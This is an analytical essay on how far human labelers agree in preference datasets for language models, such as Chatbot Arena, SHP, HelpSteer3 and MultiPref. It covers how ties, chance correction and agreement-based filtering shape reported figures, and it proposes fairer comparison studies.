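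Agreement drops from 72% to 56% partly because people match by chance less often when they have more answers to choose from. If 30% of each group's labels were ties and the rest split evenly between left and right, chance agreement would be 33.5%, and 56% agreement would give a kappa of 0.34. Without ties, 72% agreement gives a kappa of 0.44. On that assumption, visitors and experts agree somewhat less when ties count, but kappa falls by less than raw agreement does.

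People may also use the tie button differently even when they agree about which answer is slightly better. In *BrowserArena*, Anupam, Brown and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this when they had paid participants relabel 25 tasks that AI agents had carried out on websites. The participants gave 165 new judgments, taking 57 seconds on average. Their majority choice matched the original vote 63.2% of the time, and individual participants agreed with one another 57.6% of the time. Without ties, the figures rose to 100% and 83%.

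Anupam and colleagues conclude that people differed more in how large a difference they needed to see than in which agent they thought was better. That is plausible, but the sample is tiny. With 25 tasks and simple matching, 63.2% isn't possible. It fits 12 out of 19, so they may have dropped some tasks, and removing ties would have left fewer still. The 100% is also the original vote's agreement with a majority, which is more stable than one person's choice.

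*From Feelings to Metrics* reports a similar pattern for judgments of separate qualities on ordinary prompts. Agreement was 56.9% with ties and 79.4% without them. Here the difference remains after correcting for chance, with kappa rising from 0.27 to 0.51 without ties.

In some studies, the scoring rule is hard to work out. *Ideation Arena* (2026) had at least two experts review 3,888 battles between AI-generated research ideas. It reports that pairs of experts agreed 56.8% of the time on overall quality, counting a tie as half a vote for each side, and that Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.60. Alpha corrects for chance, so it would be lower than the agreement rate if both figures came from the same simple count of matches. The researchers presumably scored partial agreement differently in the two calculations, so neither figure is easy to compare with the other studies.

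### Relabeling old votes

The meaning of "both are bad" can change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. Fourteen pairs had many votes in both years, and the share of "both are bad" votes rose in every one, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

The same people became harsher, with the share rising by 1.9 percentage points a month among 24,508 voters whom the researchers could follow for at least a month. (They identified voters by network address, so some "voters" may be several people.) But among votes that named a winner in 2024, the stronger model's share stayed flat.

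An expert who relabels a two-year-old battle today may therefore reject both answers even though the original visitor was happy with one. This would lower any agreement rate that counts "both are bad" votes, even if the visitor and the expert would rank the answers the same way. Agreement among votes that name a winner should be less affected, although a stable win rate doesn't prove that individual choices stayed the same. Relabeling battles within a few days of the original vote would be safer.

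### When people can run the code

In *BigCodeArena*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) relabeled a larger sample from a site where visitors can run the code that two models write. Running the code makes errors easier for both the visitor and the expert to notice. Two programmers with more than five years' experience each judged 470 sessions, taking up to ten minutes per session. They ran all the code and interacted with the results.

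The experts agreed with the visitors' original votes 80.4% and 86.0% of the time (kappas of 0.61 and 0.72), an average of 83.2%. They also agreed with each other 83.2% of the time (kappa of 0.67). Zhuo and colleagues attribute most of the remaining disagreement to how people used the programs. Two programs may both work but handle inputs or error messages differently, and the experts may not have tried the same things.

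Each of these kappas implies chance agreement of about 50%. Chance agreement would have been lower if ties had been a common third answer, so the researchers seem to have coded votes by side and either left out ties or had very few of them.

The original voters were also unusual. Some of the votes came from 15 volunteers with programming expertise, whom Zhuo and colleagues recruited and gave detailed guidelines. Of about 14,000 sessions, the sample came from 4,731 that had at least two exchanges and in which someone had run the code. The results therefore show that engaged users and experts can agree well about working programs, but they are weaker evidence that ordinary visitors would agree with experts.

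### What the results imply about two visitors

None of these studies directly measures how often two visitors would agree, but visitor-expert and expert-expert agreement together set a lower limit on it. This derivation uses the mean preference μ from earlier, which is 1 when everyone prefers the first answer and −1 when everyone prefers the second. Let μᵥ be the mean preference of people in the visitor's position, and let μₑ be the mean preference of experts. Without ties:

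visitor-expert agreement = (1 + average of μᵥμₑ) / 2

expert-expert agreement = (1 + average of μₑ²) / 2

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the square of the average of μᵥμₑ can't exceed the average of μᵥ² times the average of μₑ². If c is visitor-expert agreement, e is expert-expert agreement and both are above one half:

visitor-visitor agreement ≥ (1 + (2c − 1)² / (2e − 1)) / 2

For VisionArena, c is 0.72 and e is 0.77, so two visitors should agree at least 68% of the time. The lower bound is 83% for BigCodeArena, 78% for GPT-4-Turbo against GPT-3.5-Turbo, and 66% for GPT-4-Turbo against Llama-2-13B. The 66% bound isn't useful, because the 81.2% win rate in visitors' votes already implies at least 69% agreement if there were no ties.

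These limits assume that the experts are random draws from a larger group and that everyone votes independently. Small samples also make them imprecise. If the true visitor-expert agreement in VisionArena were 67% instead of 72%, its limit would fall from 68% to 61%. "People in the visitor's position" means people who wanted the same thing from the prompt, and another visitor who reads it may want something else.

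### A study of closely matched models

A new study should compare current models with similar scores, because Arena's rankings of those models most need support. A site can give voters more of these comparisons, as *RSI Arena* (2026), an event at an AI conference, did from its third day by sending more battles to models with close ratings.

Researchers could draw battles at random from different visitors, including ties, and show each one to two other visitors and two experts. None of these four people should see the models' names or earlier votes. Comparing the two other visitors' labels with the experts' would separate the effect of expertise from the effect of not having written the prompt. If the two other visitors agree with each other more than either agrees with the person who wrote the prompt, expertise can't be the reason.

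To test how much context matters, the original visitors could write a sentence about what they want before they see the answers. The researchers would then show that sentence to a random half of the outsiders. If those outsiders agree with the visitor more often than the other half do, missing context accounts for some of the disagreement. To test for mistakes, the researchers could show visitors an expert's fact-check and ask whether they still prefer the same answer. Some of the original visitors should also judge their own battle again a few days later, without new information, because people sometimes change their minds anyway.

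Everyone should have all four voting options, and those who choose "tie" or "both are bad" should then say which answer they would pick if they had to. The researchers could publish the full table of responses so that others can calculate agreement under any tie rule and code the votes by side or by model.

The study would also need checks for careless labeling. *RSI Arena* included battles in which one answer was off-topic, and voters passed 100 of 102 such tests in its first stage. But an off-topic answer is easy to spot, so passing doesn't show that a voter read closely when both answers were good. *RSI Arena* also rejected votes from people who hadn't had time to read both answers. In all, 394 of 1,685 votes in ordinary battles failed its checks. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of 972 judgments because of incomplete responses, failed attention checks or other irregular behavior.

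A few hundred battles would be enough to estimate each agreement rate, but detecting a five-point gap between two rates requires more. If both rates are near 70% and come from separate battles, a study needs about 1,300 battles per rate for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Measuring both rates on the same battles could reduce this number. At four minutes per battle, 1,300 battles would take each expert about 87 hours.

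## How these signals compare with paid annotation

Someone who pays for labels can decide how many people judge each pair, what they should look for and which answers they can give. SHP is built from existing Reddit votes, which offer none of this control. Chatbot Arena controls which answers voters can give, but not who visits or what they ask.

| | SHP | Chatbot Arena | Paid annotation |
|---|---|---|---|
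| Who judges | Reddit users who see a comment and vote | Visitors to the site | Crowdworkers, trained labelers or screened experts |
| Whose prompt | Another user's post | The visitor's own | Usually someone else's, sometimes their own |
| Instructions | None about comparing two comments | Pick the better answer, by any standard | Often detailed guidelines |
| Incentive | No pay | Free use of chatbots | Wages, and sometimes dismissal for poor work |
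| Independence of judgments | Voters can see earlier votes | One blind vote per pair, but one person may vote on many pairs | Usually separate, though labelers may discuss hard cases |
| Ties | Not recorded | "Tie" and "both are bad" | Depends on the project |
| Repeat labels | None | None in ordinary voting | Possible, but some projects collect few or none |
| Labeler identity | Unknown | Anonymous, though some data link one visitor's votes | Known to the organizers, but not always released |

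### The early figures

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI hired people to compare summaries of Reddit posts. Labelers marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. To measure how often labelers agreed with researchers, the team used only which summary each person preferred and dropped comparisons where either person was indifferent.

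Labelers agreed with one another 72% of the time in the training data, the rate we would get if people split about 83–17 on every pair. On comparisons between summaries from a single model, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time (±4 points).

OpenAI usually collected only one label per comparison. Repeat labels came from a shared pool that supplied 10% to 20% of each labeler's questions. OpenAI kept only trainees who agreed with the researchers often enough and later fired its lowest performers, so the 72% describes a group selected partly for agreement. Researchers agreed on about 95% of comparisons after discussing them with each other, but their labels were no longer independent.

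*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that the labelers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time (±1.5). They had passed a screening test. A second group, from the same vendors but not screened this way, agreed 77.3% of the time (±1.3). These figures give no sign that screening raises agreement, but they don't show that it lowers agreement either, because the two groups may not have judged the same pairs.

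Anthropic found less agreement when it collected HH-RLHF. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time on which response was better. Anthropic had selected workers mainly for the quality and variety of their conversations with the model, not for agreement. The workers also wrote the prompts themselves, so researchers checking their labels were judging responses to someone else's prompts, like the experts who relabeled Arena votes.

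These figures don't show that OpenAI had better labelers than Anthropic, because the projects used different responses, gave different instructions and compared different kinds of people.

### Different questions and different choices

Agreement can change with the question. *Safe RLHF* (2023) had crowdworkers judge helpfulness and safety separately, and they agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety. When crowdworkers gave one overall preference instead, on responses from the same round of the project, agreement fell to 61.7%, probably because each person had to decide how much helpfulness to give up for safety. Arena also asks for one overall choice, so its visitors might agree less often than paid workers answering a narrower question, even if the two groups had identical tastes.

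The students who labeled pairs of answers for *RMB* (2024), a test of reward models, agreed 70% of the time about which answer was more helpful and 86% of the time about which was less harmful. For each prompt, the researchers gave them a list of features that a good answer might have, some written by an AI model, and told them to pick the five most important before deciding. Two students with the same list may agree more often than two people who have to decide for themselves what matters.

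The number of options also affects agreement rates. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI project, had people pick the best of four texts. Its authors and hired labelers agreed 44% of the time on a sentiment task and 38% of the time on summaries of Reddit posts (both ±5 points). These figures are far below 72%, but chance alone would give only 25% with four equally popular options. The corresponding kappas are 0.25 and 0.17. With two evenly split options, the same kappas would mean agreement of 63% and 59%, which is low but above the 50% expected by chance.

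As with the relabeled Arena votes, agreement also depends heavily on how ties are counted. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) describes a test in which trained internal annotators and people hired from the general public judged the same 209 pairs. Both groups could rate the first response as better than, the same as or worse than the second. They gave the same answer 70% of the time. Among pairs with a winner, they agreed 77% of the time and chose opposite winners 6.5% of the time.

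Those last two percentages add up to 83.5%. The remaining 16.5% are presumably pairs on which one group named a winner and the other called a tie. If so, the groups agreed on 92% of the pairs for which both named a winner (77 of every 83.5). The same labels therefore give agreement of 70%, 77% or 92%, depending on how we treat ties.

### When the filter produces the agreement

Organizers of paid annotation often remove labels that disagree before they measure agreement. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that annotators' ratings of helpfulness initially had a weighted kappa of 0.465. This version of kappa penalizes large differences between ratings much more than small ones. Kappa rose to 0.706 after the project used up to five annotators per response, kept the three who agreed most and had every annotation reviewed at least twice. Some of the increase may reflect corrected mistakes, but discarding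 the ratings that disagree most would raise kappa even if none of them were mistaken.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, describe a larger dataset from the chip company Nvidia with 40,476 pairs. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part, and three to five of them judged each pair. They chose among six ratings:

- −3, −2 or −1 if the first response was much better, better or slightly better
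- 1, 2 or 3 if the second response was slightly better, better or much better

They could also say that neither response was valid, but they couldn't call a tie.

Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.890, far higher than the values reported for most preference datasets. They calculated it after removing every pair that any annotator had called invalid. For each remaining pair, they kept the three closest ratings, and they dropped the pair if those three still differed by more than 2 points. They attribute the high kappa to this filtering, careful recruitment and quality control.

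The filter alone could account for most of Nvidia's kappa of 0.890. If three annotators picked their ratings at random and we kept only the pairs whose three ratings were within 2 points of one another, about 28% of pairs would remain, with a weighted kappa of about 0.8. (It is 0.76 if we treat the six ratings as equal steps and 0.83 if we use their numerical values, which skip zero.) Nvidia's annotators surely weren't guessing, but a kappa calculated after this filter is weak evidence of how well they agreed before it.

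With five annotators, the second step can't remove any pair of responses, because at least three annotators must favor the same response, and three ratings on the same side can't differ by more than 2 points. If the ratings are 3, 2, 2, −2 and −3, the filter keeps the first three, and the annotators appear unanimous. Yet only four of the ten possible pairs of annotators favored the same response.

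This may be a sensible way to remove careless labels from training data, but it makes the released ratings a poor source for measuring agreement.

### Does a stronger preference predict the next person's choice?

If one annotator says a response is much better, another annotator should be more likely to choose it too. The suggested use of SHP's score ratio as a measure of preference strength rests on a similar assumption. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) tested the assumption about annotators on HelpSteer3.

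The researchers set aside one annotator's rating for each pair. If the other annotators all favored the same response, the researchers averaged those annotators' ratings to measure how strong the preference was, then checked whether the remaining annotator also chose that response. They repeated this for each annotator. The table gives the results for the development set.

| Average strength of the other ratings | Votes set aside | Same choice |
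|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Above 1.5 and below 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

Agreement was 3.65 points higher in the strongest group than in the weakest (95% interval 2.98 to 4.32), and a larger part of the data showed a similar difference.

However, Nvidia's filter guarantees the two 100% results. An average above 1.5 means at least one of the other annotators gave a rating of 2 or 3 in that direction. Even the mildest opposing rating is 3 points from a 2, so the filter would have removed either that rating or the whole pair. In the released data, an annotator can disagree with the others only if both of them chose "slightly better".

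Khorasani and colleagues warn that their 100% figures don't mean universal agreement, because they counted only cases in which the other annotators agreed. This filter would also produce the same pattern even if preference strength predicted nothing. Stronger preferences are probably easier to reproduce, but testing this requires the unfiltered ratings.

### Experts and crowdworkers on the same pairs

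Unlike SHP and Arena, MultiPref has separate labels from several annotators for each pair. It contains 10,461 pairs, and according to *ResponseRank* (2025), two crowdworkers and two experts judged each one. The experts had graduate degrees in the relevant subject. The 227 annotators called a tie about 26% of the time.

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), a single-author preprint, used these labels to compare the two annotator pools. The two experts on each pair disagreed 50.1% of the time. This figure appears to include cases where one expert called a tie and the other named a winner, so it isn't comparable with OpenAI's 72% agreement, which left out indifferent answers.

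Agreement still looks low after a rough correction for chance. If experts called ties 26% of the time and otherwise favored the second response by 1.78 to 1, the lean Jha finds in the labels, chance agreement would be about 36% and kappa only about 0.2.

With only two people in each pool, the majority label often depends on how we break ties. Jha avoids this by using only the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The experts and crowdworkers still gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs and chose opposite winners on 9.2%.

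The preprint repeats the comparison with human votes from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions from the group behind Chatbot Arena. The two pools are the benchmark's authors and the experts they recruited. On 246 comparisons where each pool was unanimous, the two pools gave different labels 30.5% of the time and picked opposite winners 8.5% of the time.

Ordinary disagreement among annotators could produce these reversals even if experts and crowdworkers had the same preferences. Suppose 80% of people in both pools preferred response A on every pair. Two experts would both pick A 64% of the time and both pick B 4% of the time, and so would two crowdworkers. The two experts would agree with each other, and the two crowdworkers would too, on about 46% of response pairs. On 11% of those, the experts would prefer one response and the crowdworkers the other.

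To show that the pools differ, we would have to check whether an expert and a crowdworker disagree more often than two people from the same pool. If the rates are the same, it makes little difference which pool a label comes from. MultiPref has the labels for this test, and the result would be more useful than the 9.2%, which Jha calculated from the minority of pairs on which both pools were unanimous.

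### Identical rankings, different labels

Despite this disagreement, the expert and crowd labels produced the same ranking of MultiPref's six models. The two pools in MT-Bench also produced identical rankings of six models.

Most disagreements can cancel out over thousands of pairs. The ranking changes only if one pool favors a model more often overall than the other does, by enough to close the gap to the model ranked next to it.

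Jha estimates how likely switching pools is to make at least two models swap places in the ranking. Switching pools changed each model's win rate by between −2.1 and +2.8 points, and the difference between two models' changes had a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. If six models were spread evenly over MultiPref's range of win rates, neighboring models would be 4 points apart, and the chance of at least one swap would be 0.28. With ten models, the gaps would be 2.2 points and the chance would be 0.86. With 20 models, the chance would be almost 1.

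The exact probabilities are uncertain. The 28% chance of any swap in the ranking assumes gaps of 4 points between neighboring models, but the real gaps between the six models were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. Jha gives the closest two models a 38% chance of swapping, so on the same assumptions the chance of any swap in the real ranking must be at least 38%. Applying the method to all five real gaps gives about 60%. Resampling the real data also gave 28%, which Jha takes as support for the method, but the match may be a coincidence. The estimate of the typical movement also comes from only six models.

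The argument is still sound in its general direction. More models in the same range means smaller gaps between them, and smaller gaps are easier to reverse. Arena's leaderboard has hundreds of models, so a different group of voters would very likely change at least part of its order.

A stable ranking or a narrow confidence interval on Arena doesn't show that people agree about individual answers. A company choosing between two chatbots may need only the ranking, but someone training a reward model uses each label separately, so disagreements about individual pairs end up in the training data.

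How well a language model judge agrees with humans also depends on which humans the organizers hired. Jha tested three such judges on MultiPref, and all three matched the crowd's majority more often than the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 points.

### Paying people to judge their own conversations

Paid annotation doesn't always produce more than one label for each item. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) paid 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, £9 an hour to talk to 21 language models. Each participant wrote an opening prompt and rated up to four answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers limited answers to about 50 words, partly so that length wouldn't sway the ratings. They gave no guidelines about what makes an answer good because they wanted to record people's own views.

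PRISM links every rating to a pseudonymous participant and a detailed profile, so researchers can study one person's ratings across several conversations. But each of the 8,011 conversations has only one participant, so researchers can't use PRISM, like Arena, to measure how often two people agree about the same answers.

In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) introduce HUMAINE, which is close to a paid version of Arena. They recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK through Prolific, a company that supplies paid research participants, and recorded their age, ethnicity and politics. Participants chose their own topics and sent each message to two anonymous models at once. Each conversation had to last at least three turns, and the median was six. Participants then picked an overall winner or a tie, and judged the models on four narrower qualities.

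10% of people called a tie on the overall winner, but 65% did on "trust, ethics and safety", probably because many ordinary conversations don't test a model's ethics and so gave people nothing to compare. Participants aged 55 and over called slightly more ties overall than those under 35 (12.5% compared with 9.7%).

Age also made the most difference to the rankings. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans under 35 and second among Britons under 35. Among people 55 and over, it came fifth in the US and tenth in the UK.

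HUMAINE provides better evidence of differences between people than Arena's prompt languages do, because it records who the voters are. But each participant judged only their own conversation, so the data still can't separate differences in taste from differences in topic.

### What each kind of label is good for

Reddit users and Arena visitors often have a real problem to solve. Someone who asks how to rescue a sauce, for example, knows whether an answer helped. Paid annotators usually judge answers to other people's requests, as in HelpSteer3, where the prompts come from real chatbot users. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, but the researchers asked for some of them to be about values or controversial subjects, so those prompts were not necessarily questions the participants already had.

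Natural signals also come from far more people. Arena had tens of thousands of voters in early 2024, while MultiPref had 227 annotators. Of the 21 summary labelers who answered OpenAI's survey, 45% were American and 30% were Filipino. A reward model trained on the judgments of so few people may learn their habits along with more widely shared preferences.

Petrova and colleagues criticize Arena for relying on self-selected, anonymous visitors who often judge after a brief exchange. The criticism is fair, although they work for Prolific, which sells access to paid participants. They weighted their own results to match census data, which corrects for the characteristics they recorded but not for whatever makes someone sign up for paid online studies.

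Paid annotation has a clear advantage for measuring agreement. The organizers can hide annotators' answers from one another, which avoids the herding that affects Reddit votes. They can also collect repeat labels and record who gave each one.

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses information about who the labelers are to try to tell careless labeling from real differences between groups. Its statistical model assumes that each group has its own right answer for each item, and that each person either gives their group's answer or ignores the item and responds by habit. A labeler looks careless if they often disagree with their own group, but not if they disagree only with the other group.

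They tested the model on simulated labels from 150 annotators, 20% of them in a minority group, with five labels per item. Its estimates of how careful each annotator was correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for an older model that assumes one right answer for everybody. The simulation suits the method because everyone in a group shares the same opinion. In real data, the model could rate someone with unusual tastes as careless. Still, estimating each annotator's care isn't possible at all with SHP.

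Instructions help ensure that annotators who disagree are answering the same question, but they can also lead annotators to agree on how to apply the rules when their tastes differ. Nvidia asked its code annotators to check whether responses had enough comments and followed established style. Two programmers who both find comments annoying could follow those instructions, agree perfectly on which response is better, and still prefer the other one for their own work. Arena's visitors can use whatever standard they like, which probably lowers agreement but reflects what they want more accurately.

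### Why the percentages can't be compared directly

The same annotators can have different agreement rates on two datasets if one has more easy pairs. Suppose they split 90–10 on easy pairs, so two of them agree 82% of the time, and 60–40 on hard pairs, so two of them agree 52% of the time. Their agreement rate would be 76% on a dataset with 80% easy pairs and 58% on one with 20% easy pairs.

In real projects, agreement varies with the difficulty of the comparisons. In OpenAI's summary work, researchers agreed with one another about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, between two varied summaries from the same model, and about 80% of the time on the easiest, between a model's summary and one written by a person. Organizers can also choose harder pairs on purpose. HUMAINE's software picked the models whose contest was most uncertain, because those votes add the most to a ranking. SHP's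 timing rule may make pairs easier.

We can't correct for this just by checking how far apart the two models are in quality. Jha divided MultiPref's pairs into three groups by that difference. The expert and crowd majorities differed on about half the pairs in every group, from 48% for closely matched models to 51% for widely separated ones. Two models of very different quality can still give answers that people find hard to choose between.

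### A fair test

A fair comparison would have the same people judge pairs from all three sources, using the same answer options. Researchers could draw 400 pairs each from SHP, Arena and a paid dataset, taking the paid pairs before any filtering for agreement. They would need to check that the pairs came from different Reddit posts and different Arena visitors.

Two unpaid volunteers, two crowdworkers and two experts would then judge every pair, giving 7,200 labels. They would all answer the same question using the same buttons. As in the study of closely matched models, they would judge blind, and anyone who called a tie would also name the answer they would pick if they had to.

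*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* comes closest to this, since its two groups judged the same pairs with the same three choices. But it used only 209 pairs, drawn from one company's internal prompts, and it reports agreement only between the groups. Two labels per pair from each group would also show how often people within a group disagree.

The results would separate the effect of the pairs from the effect of the annotators, which published agreement percentages combine. If crowdworkers agreed with one another 75% of the time on the paid pairs and 65% on Arena's, Arena's pairs would be harder for them to agree on. If experts agreed more often than volunteers on the same Arena pairs, the difference would come from the annotators. With 400 pairs from each source, the study could detect only a large gap.

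Researchers could also check how often the new labels match the original ones. A low match rate for Arena might only mean that its pairs are hard, so researchers should compare it with how often the new judges match one another on those pairs. If two volunteer judges agree with each other 65% of the time and with the Arena visitor 65% of the time, the visitor's vote predicts a volunteer's choice about as well as another volunteer's vote would. SHP's original labels are based on a crowd's scores, so they could match individual judges more often than the judges match one another.

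To test the effect of instructions, the researchers could give each pool of judges detailed guidelines for a random half of the pairs and only the basic question for the rest. Both judges in a pool would need to see the same version for a given pair. If agreement rose with the guidelines but the new labels matched the original Arena votes less often, the guidelines would have made the judges more consistent by moving them away from what visitors wanted.
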